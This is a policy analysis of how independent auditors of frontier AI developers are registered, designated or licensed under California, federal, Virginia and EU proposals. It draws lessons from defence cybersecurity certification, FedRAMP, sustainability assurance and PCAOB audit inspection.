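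An IVO could lose its designation for failing to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts that impair its independence or poor record-keeping. Lapses in cybersecurity also count, which makes sense because an overseer may hold a developer's secrets. A broader ground is conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. The agency's procedures must cover all these grounds, but the agency decides which are serious enough for suspension and which for termination. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods, relevant changes to its governance and funding, and any changes to the information in its application.

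Under SB 813, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in California. An IVO's designation is therefore useful to a developer mainly as a signal to customers and as evidence in court. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is relevant but not conclusive.

Earlier versions gave developers much more protection. In the first, certification by an approved private body would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. A still later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The Legislature dropped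 the commission as well. This history fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identified in state AI legislation up to June 2026, in which the most demanding proposals failed and more modest ones became law.

The weaker protection is probably an improvement, because a strong legal shield would have given every developer a reason to hire an IVO and just as much reason to look for a lenient one. The drawback is that demand for designated IVOs may be low, at least until another law requires their services.

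### Who should write the criteria?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because it set few objective minimum qualifications. In a letter to the bill's author in August, the Alliance pointed out that the bill did not require applicants to have a particular amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation from a recognised body or independently validated methods. The bill also gave the agency no criteria for judging whether an applicant's benchmarks were technically sound. The Alliance concluded that the state risked lending its credibility to organisations of very uneven quality.

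Some of the Alliance's members are companies that IVOs might assess, but its description of the text was accurate, and the enacted version added none of these requirements. Some of the possible remedies are much better than others. A minimum number of years of AI auditing would be hard to apply, because frontier AI auditing in the full sense barely exists. It might admit a consulting firm with a long record of checking hiring software and exclude a two-year-old non-profit that had tested the latest models. Existing accreditation has a similar weakness, because it mostly concerns how companies manage AI. Independent validation is the most promising of the four. For example, an applicant could show that its methods find flaws that someone else planted.

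One good reason to leave the details to an agency is that a legislature may not return to a statute for years, whereas SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and good practice change. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a related argument for federal licensing of private verifiers. It says the government can't simply run the necessary tests itself because adequate tests don't exist yet, and the science will need rebuilding as models gain new capabilities.

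That is a good reason to keep test methods out of the statute, but a much weaker reason to say nothing about how applicants prove their competence. SB 813 could have required a practical test, or a review of past work by outside experts, and left the agency to design it. The agency can still do this before January 2028.

Whether the agency does so may depend on who advises it. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers understand the systems, but they would be helping to write the entry rules for the people who check their employers. Drawing them from competitors limits any single company's influence, but the companies may share an interest in lenient overseers. The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature and publish its criteria, so outsiders will at least be able to criticise them.

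### The proposed federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would create a true licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It would require every "very large" frontier developer to hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, from June, that would have given that power to CAISI's director.

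Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant submits a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep those methods up to date, and how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them. The plan also names any subcontractors and gives the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work. The Under Secretary's regulations would provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel of biologists, for instance, could judge whether an applicant's tests for biological weapons make sense, which Commerce Department officials may not be able to do.

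The Under Secretary would need to make at least two findings before issuing a licence. The first is that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry as a whole, not just from a single auditee. The second is that every element of the plan is adequate to *ensure* that the models the applicant assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

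No assessor could ensure that, since the developer controls the model and can ignore advice, so nobody would qualify if the words were read literally. An Under Secretary would more likely read them as requiring a credible plan, and the strength of the licence would then depend heavily on who held the office.

The timetable makes this discretion more important. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on work. The duty would never begin if no applicant qualified, but if even one small firm did, the year would start for every very large developer at once. The Under Secretary could therefore have to choose between lowering the standard and leaving the biggest developers without an IVO. It would help somewhat that licensed IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining fully responsible for it.

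The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated a shortage of IVOs. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market, and how independent they are of the industry. If a report showed a shortage, Congress would have to pass another law or persuade the Under Secretary to act.

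### Losing the federal licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
- a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk;
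- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had broken its other obligations under the Act.

The fourth ground is unusual because it makes a licence depend on results. An IVO could keep perfect records, follow its plan exactly and still lose its licence because the models it approved were too dangerous. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence for inadequate mitigation alone, before any disaster occurred. An IVO is exempt if it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out.

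Suppose an IVO finds that a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks are easy to bypass. The IVO recommends a stronger filter, but the developer delays, and attackers use the model to shut down a hospital network. The IVO would keep its licence if the stronger filter would have been adequate. It could lose the licence if it had missed the weakness or recommended a filter that would not have worked.

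This gives an IVO good reason to look hard for problems, but it might also encourage defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness. The bill limits this tactic by requiring the IVO, however many corrections it recommends, to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate.

A bigger difficulty is that revocation would be mandatory even though the market may contain very few IVOs. If two IVOs assessed all the largest developers, removing one could leave several developers without an assessor. An official who wanted to avoid that might be reluctant to make the finding that triggers revocation. Suspending a licence, or limiting the risks an IVO may assess, would often be more practical. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action or lose its licence, which might allow these intermediate steps.

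### Near-total immunity from lawsuits

On paper, an IVO could easily lose its licence. But if it was licensed at the time of an assessment, it would be immune, under federal and state law, from claims for losses connected with a catastrophic risk of the model it assessed, even if its licence was later revoked.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from the federal law that shields makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. Under that definition, the wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing there was no legal or factual justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk. Even extreme carelessness is not enough. An IVO that followed its statutory duties and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

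The procedure would also favour the IVO. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. They also could not demand the IVO's internal documents, where evidence of intent would normally be, until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled. A company that lost $2 billion when a model wrecked its computer systems could not sue the IVO, because the exception covers only death and physical injury.

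The main argument for immunity is that without it there might be no IVOs. The smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under the bill is about 14 times METR's recent $71 million in commitments. No organisation of that size could pay such a claim, and insurers have little experience to help them price the cover.

Still, the bill goes further than it needs to. A cap on damages would also make the risk insurable, while keeping some financial penalty for gross negligence. Because the immunity is so broad and the bill's fines for breaches of the assessment rules fall on developers, it is left to the Under Secretary to discipline IVOs. If the Under Secretary is reluctant to revoke licences because there are so few IVOs, they will face little penalty for a bad assessment. AB 1405 and SB 813 give auditors no comparable immunity, so people harmed by a negligent audit in California could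 try to sue under ordinary state law.

### Federal auditors who need no licence

The FRONTIER Act also provides for a second kind of overseer, the independent auditor. Each "large" frontier developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to commission an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence but would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

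The bill does not name anyone to check this competence before the audit, so in practice the developer would judge it when choosing the auditor. An unqualified auditor could still be discovered afterwards. The audit report must list the personnel involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Rivals, journalists and officials could then ask whether the people named were qualified.

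The different treatment makes some sense, because checking whether a company kept its promises resembles ordinary auditing more than judging whether a model is acceptably safe does. But a company's promises may concern matters that only a specialist can check, such as whether its tests drew out a model's full ability in biology. The unlicensed audits would also start first, within a year of enactment for existing large developers, while the first IVO assessments would have to wait for regulations, applications and licences.

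The immunity applies only to licensed IVOs. A compliance auditor could therefore face an ordinary negligence claim for work the bill treats as easier, while an IVO that made a worse mistake would be protected. Cautious accounting firms might seek an IVO licence for this reason even if they mainly wanted compliance work, although it is not clear that the licence would protect them during that work.

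### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has made little legislative progress. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill. She published an outline on 19 November, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was still to come (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

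Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the outline would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The outline would also let stronger state laws survive, whereas the July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. California's two new laws might have survived even the July version, because AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors and SB 813 is voluntary for developers.

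Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce theirs again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers. This probably improves the chances of Trahan's version relative to the July one. The licensing provisions could change considerably before anyone applies for a licence.

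### Other ways in

Anthropic has circulated a weaker federal alternative. Its draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department, without needing a licence, and periodically assess developers and their models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that an evaluator would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe listed in the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

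Under this draft, the department could use an evaluator's report to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, so it is odd that the draft gives so little weight to the evaluator's qualifications. A judge would presumably ask about them, but only after the developer had chosen the evaluator and the evaluator had reported a danger. If the evaluator failed to report one, the matter would never reach a judge. The draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

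Virginia's licensing law for independent verification organisations (IVOs), HB 797, took effect on 1 July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Two months later, SB 813's author announced a framework for third-party assessment as the first in the nation. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes a scheme in which Virginia's information technology agency, advised by an expert board, licenses organisations to assess AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. BillTrack50's *Virginia Information Technologies Agency; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026) summarises a version that allows the agency to issue licences but does not require it to, so the agency may never license any overseers.

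In Massachusetts, the argument has been about whether to require audits at all. When the state Senate's AI safety provision was before a committee of both chambers, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI objected to its AI language. OpenAI asked lawmakers to consider annual third-party audits like those in Illinois, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies as the first state to require them. Copying the Illinois requirement would increase demand for auditors, but Massachusetts would still have to decide who is qualified to do the audits.

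Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission selects individual independent experts for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Each member publicly declares their interests. The Commission must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. In 2025 it invited applications for 60 places, with renewable two-year terms.

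The panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the Union. The Commission may also appoint panel members, or other experts who meet the same conditions, to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts answer to the regulator and are not chosen by the developer, so they have much less temptation to please the company they evaluate. But 60 part-time advisers could not regularly audit the whole industry, and the requirement to be independent of every provider excludes many of the people who know frontier models best.

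### What the credential tells someone reading a report

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a frontier model. The developer sends it a report in which an auditor finds the developer's safeguards adequate, and the hospital's managers look at the auditor's credential to decide how far to trust the finding.

| Credential | What the reader can reasonably infer | What the reader still does not know |
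|---|---|---|
| California registration | The auditor has disclosed its methods and accepted rules that could lead to its removal | Whether anyone outside the firm has judged its competence |
| California IVO designation | The state has compared the organisation with published criteria | How demanding the criteria are, until the agency writes them |
| Federal IVO licence, July bill | An official has approved the organisation's plan, after considering its staff's qualifications and its independence | Whether the methods work on the newest models |
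| Federal compliance audit, July bill | A named person has signed the report and disclosed the team's conflicts | Whether anyone except the developer checked the auditor's competence |
| Registration under Anthropic's draft | The evaluator is on a federal list | Whether the evaluator is any good |
| EU scientific panel membership | The Commission has chosen the person for expertise and independence from providers | Whether the person is skilled at the particular test in question |

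Of the American options, the federal licence would offer the most assurance, mainly because an official would have to approve the applicant's methods and could consult specialists. The California designation could match it if the agency adopts a demanding test, but could otherwise add little to registration. Registration alone should hardly change the managers' opinion of the auditor's skill, although it gives them somewhere to send complaints.

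The credentials also differ in how soon they would reflect the departure of a key specialist, such as an organisation's only biologist. A California registration could remain accurate, because AB 1405 does not require a list of staff. A designated IVO would report a change in its stated qualifications in its next annual report, possibly many months later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the departure could amount to a failure to follow the approved plan, and the lead partner would have to certify in every assessment report, at least twice a year, that the IVO was qualified to conduct the assessment. This is the better approach because it connects the organisation's competence to the particular report.

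The managers may learn more from the contents of the report than from the credential. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to describe the limits of its audit, including anything within its scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access or evidence. A reader who learns that the auditor had four days, saw no internal records and could not test the latest version of the model can judge how far to discount a favourable conclusion. California does not require the auditor or the developer to publish this information, so customers would have to ask for the full report. They have reason to be suspicious of a developer that offers only the registration number.

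## How other fields built a supply of assessors from nothing

Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from January 2028, whether or not enough people can do them by then. Governments have required outside checks before the assessors or methods were ready in other fields too. The Pentagon ordered security checks on its suppliers when there were no qualified assessors. The US government required them for cloud services when only a handful of firms were approved to do them, and the European Union required assurance of companies' sustainability reports while the methods were still unsettled. The three schemes had very different results.

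### Defence contractors

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and many hold sensitive but unclassified information. In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules for protecting it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under the current design, an outside firm checks contractors that hold defence-related information of this kind against 110 requirements every three years.

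The law firm Perkins Coie noted in 2020 that there were no qualified assessors. The department left a new non-profit, now called the Cyber AB, to produce them under a contract that paid it nothing. The Cyber AB began by choosing 73 provisional assessors from more than 500 applicants, mostly at random, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's Contractor Cybersecurity Program Approaches Testing Phase*, and gave them online study and four days of classes. ANSI, the US standards institute, puts the number chosen that summer at 101. FedScoop explained that the provisional assessors were to carry out mock assessments and report what they learned, without passing or failing anyone.

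Choosing at random was fair to the applicants but a strange way to pick people who would also help refine the assessment standard. Progress then stalled. In July 2021 the accreditation body, first called CMMC-AB, planned to nearly double the number of assessors within four months (Friedman, 2021, *CMMC accreditation body begins training for new provisional assessors*). That November the department announced a redesign, and it did not complete the main rule until October 2024. On its website, the accreditation body was still telling people who had applied in 2020 that nobody had authorised the class they needed.

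The supply of assessors grew once the rule was in place. The table combines counts from the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025), ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), GAO, ExecutiveGov and The Cyber AB (2026).

| Date | Authorised assessor firms | Certified assessors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 48 | no count |
| February 2025 | no count | 314 |
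| July 2025 | no count | 455 |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 |
| May 2026 | 103 | no count |
| August 2026 | over 110 | over 1,100 |

The number of assessors reached only about 300 in four and a half years, then more than tripled in the last 18 months of this period.

### Were there enough assessors?

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase Two of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, which would have made outside assessment a standard condition of new contracts from November. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that contractors would assess themselves in the meantime, with some checks by government staff. The suspension memo, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026), cited high costs, complex timelines and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". The Small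 Business Administration counted roughly 100 assessor firms for more than 120,000 small businesses.

Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, disagreed. In *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready*, it argued that for eight months running, assessment capacity had exceeded the number of companies ready to be assessed. It assumed that completing two assessments a month takes two assessors, plus half of a third assessor's time to check their work.

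Both sides could be right. On Summit 7's assumptions, 1,100 assessors could do about 880 assessments a month, or roughly 10,500 a year. Contractors had obtained about 2,000 certifications since early 2025, an average of little more than 100 a month, so assessors probably did have time to spare. But 120,000 businesses renewing every three years would need 40,000 assessments a year, nearly four times the capacity, so a deadline would have created a long queue.

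GAO had warned about this in March. The department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and officials told GAO they could issue waivers. GAO pointed out that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if they became common, could undermine the programme. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish.

Cost was a separate problem, which more assessors might have eased but not solved. A five-person company told Congress it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of respondents to the department's review supported the pause. By late October the reform task force had outlined some short- and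 medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force in mid-November.

The suspension hurt the people who had responded to the government's demand for assessors. About 80% of the assessor firms are small businesses, and the Cyber AB told the department that they could not survive another long gap while officials rewrote the rules. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in saying so, but the danger is real. If governments create a market by requiring assessments and then withdraw the requirement, fewer people will train for the next one.

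### Who checked the assessors?

The Inspector General examined 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB had not adequately verified that any of the 11 had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead on its team. It had accepted a business email address in the firm's usual format as evidence that someone was on staff. Such an address can stay active after the person leaves, and it does not show what the person does.

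For four firms, the Cyber AB never checked whether the quality lead held a certificate. Its chief executive explained that the body did not think quality leads needed technical skills. The department disagreed but had never put the requirement in writing. The 11 firms were not a random sample, so these results do not give a failure rate for all 48. However, the email check was a weakness in the procedure itself.

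Each candidate firm also had to pass the same security assessment that it would later give to others, with government staff as the assessors. This is a sensible way to start a profession because the first private assessors do not have to approve one another. The Inspector General's team watched three of these assessments and concluded that two of the firms should have failed. Neither fully met a rule about closing unused accounts, and the government assessors had excused them.

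The department had no process of its own for checking authorisations and planned to rely on the Cyber AB's future compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. A California agency or a federal Under Secretary could easily make the same mistake with AI overseers. Someone has to inspect a sample of the accreditor's files, including evidence that the named experts work there.

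### Cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for use by US agencies. The government set it up in December 2011 and had recognised nine assessor firms by May 2012. About ten years later there were around 40.

FedRAMP could start quickly because federal agencies had needed security assessments of their own systems for years, and many firms already did them against the same catalogue of controls. The programme accredited organisations instead of creating a new credential for individuals. Government staff vetted the first applicants for independence and technical competence, and later handed accreditation to A2LA, an established private body.

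The main bottleneck was the government's own review. A board drawn from three agencies could approve only about a dozen services a year, and a company that took the other route needed an agency to sponsor it. Hiring more assessors would have done little to fix either problem. But officials read the assessors' work before relying on it, which gave them a chance to catch weak reports. The programme also adopted performance standards, and a firm that fell short could lose its recognition.

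Governance review of AI developers could probably grow in a similar way, because accounting and security firms already employ people who examine records and controls. Testing a frontier model for dangerous skill in biology looks more like CMMC in 2020, but it is harder because testers lack the fixed list of requirements that CMMC's assessors had.

### Sustainability reports

Sustainability assurance is an outside check on what a company reports about matters such as its emissions and treatment of workers. Companies bought it voluntarily for years before it became a legal duty. The International Federation of Accountants and its partners followed the reports of well over a thousand large companies worldwide and found that the share with some outside assurance rose from 51% for 2019 to 69% for 2022. Accounting firms did somewhat more than half of the work, and engineering, consulting and certification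 firms did most of the rest. These figures are for companies with assurance because nobody keeps a worldwide count of qualified practitioners.

An EU directive of 2022 made assurance compulsory, starting with the largest companies' reports for 2024. It initially required limited assurance, a low standard under which the practitioner reports only that they found nothing to suggest the report was wrong. Financial auditors approved before 2024 could do the work without a new exam, but they had to learn the subject through continuing education. New entrants had to pass an exam and complete at least eight months of practical training in this work. France required existing auditors to take a 90-hour course. Each country could also admit qualified firms from outside the audit profession.

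This legally authorized many assessors almost immediately, but it did not give them the skills to match. An auditor with 20 years' experience of company accounts may never have checked a factory's emissions. Assessors also worked to several different standards, which made their conclusions hard to compare. The international auditing standards board did not publish a dedicated global standard until November 2024, near the end of the first year that the compulsory reports covered.

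Demand then shrank, as it had for CMMC assessors. Some countries were late to write the directive into national law, which left companies unsure who could legally sign. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, exempting most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally covered. Demand for AI overseers in Illinois could also shrink if Congress overrides state audit requirements before the first audit is due.

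### Tools for a first cohort

These schemes used several ways of admitting people before a normal route existed, and AI oversight could borrow most of them.

Provisional status lets people start work while the exam is still being developed. CMMC limited what provisional assessors could do, but it left hundreds of applicants waiting with no clear route to a full certificate. Provisional status can also become permanent because nobody wants to remove experienced people. For overseers, it should expire after perhaps two years and come with a published route to full status. Once fully qualified overseers exist, they should review provisional overseers' conclusions. Programs should select applicants for the quality of their work rather than by lottery.

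Admitting assessors on past experience is faster still, and the EU's treatment of auditors shows both the attraction and the risk. This approach favours people with long careers in related fields. CMMC requires its lead assessors to have five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. For AI, two or three completed evaluations, with the methods and raw results available for other experts to review, would be better evidence of competence than years in a related field.

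CMMC provides supervised practice through a junior grade, the certified professional, who may join an assessment while a certified assessor makes all the final decisions. In December 2025 there were 1,339 certified professionals and 633 assessors. The number of supervisors limits how many people can be trained this way. If a field has 20 people fit to lead an audit and each trains two others over two years, it will have 60 after two years, 180 after four and 540 after six. If a third of everyone leaves in each two-year period, perhaps for better pay at a developer, it will have only 160 after six years. Keeping people is therefore about as important as recruiting them. Supervisors can also pass on bad habits, so trainees should work under more than one.

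Mixed teams pair auditors with subject specialists. In sustainability work, for example, an accountant may sign a report that relies on an engineer's measurements. This goes wrong when the auditor cannot judge whether the specialist is competent, or when the final report omits the specialist's caveats. The specialist should see the final wording and be able to record a disagreement.

Secondments could come from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and national laboratories, whose staff have already tested frontier models or dangerous technologies. Universities could lend statisticians and biologists. Government staff could assess the first private firms, as they did under CMMC. But each secondment takes skilled staff from the home institution, and public institutes are short of the same skills. A secondee may also be reluctant to criticise work by an institute they will soon rejoin, and an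 academic's laboratory may depend on a developer for funding or computing. Short postings of six to twelve months, with these ties disclosed, would limit these problems.

Paid training places are probably the most neglected tool. Candidates for CMMC certificates took courses from private training companies before they knew when the work would arrive. A government or foundation could instead pay trainees a salary and guarantee them a first job on a real audit. The obvious risk is that trainees qualify and then join a developer. Requiring them to repay part of the cost if they leave within two years would help, although a developer could easily pay it for them. Developers could also fund places, but only through a pool that gives them no say over who gets in or what trainees learn.

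### Who should keep the standard?

Whoever admits the first assessors also needs to decide what counts as good work and remove those whose work is poor. A voluntary association of practitioners, an independent standards board or a regulator with legal powers could do this.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and co-authors argued for a standing board that would keep revising audit methods as AI changed, with members from outside the industry as well as inside it. They thought that just writing more audit standards could do harm, because the standards would be inconsistent and soon out of date, and developers could choose among them. They drew on accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where permanent institutions learn from failures and update the rules.

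Under the proposal, the board's main work would be revising methods. This addresses the worry that a syllabus would lock in immature ones, but overseers might not use the revised methods. The board would need access to audit files to know whether overseers were following its standards, and power over admission to do much if they were not.

Financial auditors in the US have worked under both self-regulation and a regulator. Before 2002 the accountants' professional association wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's quality controls. The profession funded the board that oversaw this system, and in 2000 it refused to fund special reviews of whether firms were following their independence rules. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report, which Andersen published about a month after Enron went bankrupt.

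Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects completed audits and punishes violations. Only two of its five members may be accountants. Companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients. It inspects other active firms at least once every three years.

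### What inspectors found in audits

PCAOB inspectors look for audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion.

| Year of inspection | Share of inspected audits with this failing |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

For the four largest firms, the figure was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. A failing also does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, 20 years after the reform, licensed professionals working to detailed standards often signed opinions without enough evidence. There is no good reason to expect the first AI auditors to do better.

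The inspections seem to have improved the market. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the reform, and that these firms had been worse than those that stayed. The auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a company might not survive, which suggests they were less willing to please the client.

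The audit profession could lose 600 firms because thousands of accountants remained, but losing three or four AI evaluators might leave nobody able to test for some risks. Besides expulsion, an AI inspector would need milder penalties, such as ordering a firm to repeat an audit or barring it from one kind of work.

Even a regulator with legal powers can be shut down. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate on a procedural ruling. The case for inspection is still strong, because it gives the public a yearly figure for how often large firms fall short, something the public knew little about under peer review.

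The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval. They hope it could move as fast as the private sector. The Cyber AB is a warning because it too was a private non-profit acting for a government. The arrangement would need a public inspector with access to the non-profit's files from the beginning. It should also keep training separate from accreditation. The Cyber AB owned the body that trained and certified individual assessors until December 2025, when it announced a transfer to ISACA. In *Association takes on leading role in worldwide cybersecurity certification initiative*, ISACA describes its new role as covering training, examination and certification, so one organisation still influences both how assessors are trained and how they are tested.

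### One code for several professions

AI auditors will come from accounting, computer science, biology and security, and only some of these professions have a binding code of ethics. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants faced the same problem with sustainability assurance, and in January 2025 it published ethics standards for that work that practitioners of any profession can use. The standards apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though some rules about companies' suppliers and customers take effect later.

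The standards start from the five principles in the accountants' code: integrity, objectivity, competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. A practitioner looks for threats to these principles, such as a financial interest in the client, a long friendship with its managers, or the need to check their own earlier work. The practitioner then considers whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, they must remove it, reduce it with a safeguard, or decline the work. The independence rules are about as strict as those for financial auditors when the public relies on the assurance as it would on an audit of accounts.

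The rules on outside experts are especially relevant to AI. Before relying on an expert, the practitioner has to judge whether that person is competent, capable and objective, and may not use the expert's work if they are not. An AI auditor would have to make that judgment about a biologist who had recently advised the developer.

The ethics board cannot punish people who break the standards. An accountant may answer to a professional body, but an engineer or a machine-learning researcher may not have one. A common code removes the excuse that each profession has different rules, but somebody else has to enforce it. A legislature could enforce it for AI by making compliance a condition of registration, which would be quicker than waiting for every profession to write its own code.

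### The bodies that exist for AI

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has gone furthest, publishing a working standard called AEF-1. SecureBio disclosed under that standard how little time it had with OpenAI's model. The forum is a voluntary association like those accountants had before 2002, though it is much younger and its members are far less wealthy. It is well placed to work out methods but poorly placed to discipline the people who use them, because members who depend on the same developers for access may find it hard to condemn one another's compromises.

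AVERI's main contribution has been the design for audits and accreditation that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. AVERI is a research institute, so it can propose and test arrangements, but it has no authority over auditors.

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors has a broader membership because algorithmic auditors examine systems such as hiring software as well as general-purpose models. It set out to write a code of conduct, develop training and eventually certify auditors. This work could produce useful common rules on honesty and independence, but a certificate that broad would probably be weak evidence of skill with frontier models, just as the existing ones are.

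The British government chose a slower route towards a certified profession. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it promised to bring together professional bodies and standards organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for certification or registration. These groups would also work out what information developers would need to give assurance firms. An £11 million fund would pay for new assurance methods. Starting with the framework makes sense because a government cannot certify people against skills that nobody has defined, but the code and framework alone would not increase the number of trained overseers.

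Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that he would build accreditation first and would also like insurance designed for the profession. Insurers could help enforce standards, since they can refuse to cover a careless firm without waiting for a regulator, but they would first need a record of which audits had failed.

### What a licence would do to the supply

Some of these bodies may eventually ask for a legal monopoly for their members, as many professions have. Economists have studied the effects by comparing American states that license an occupation with states that do not. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15% and cut employment in the occupation by about 29%. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated that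 it reduced the supply of workers by 17% to 27%.

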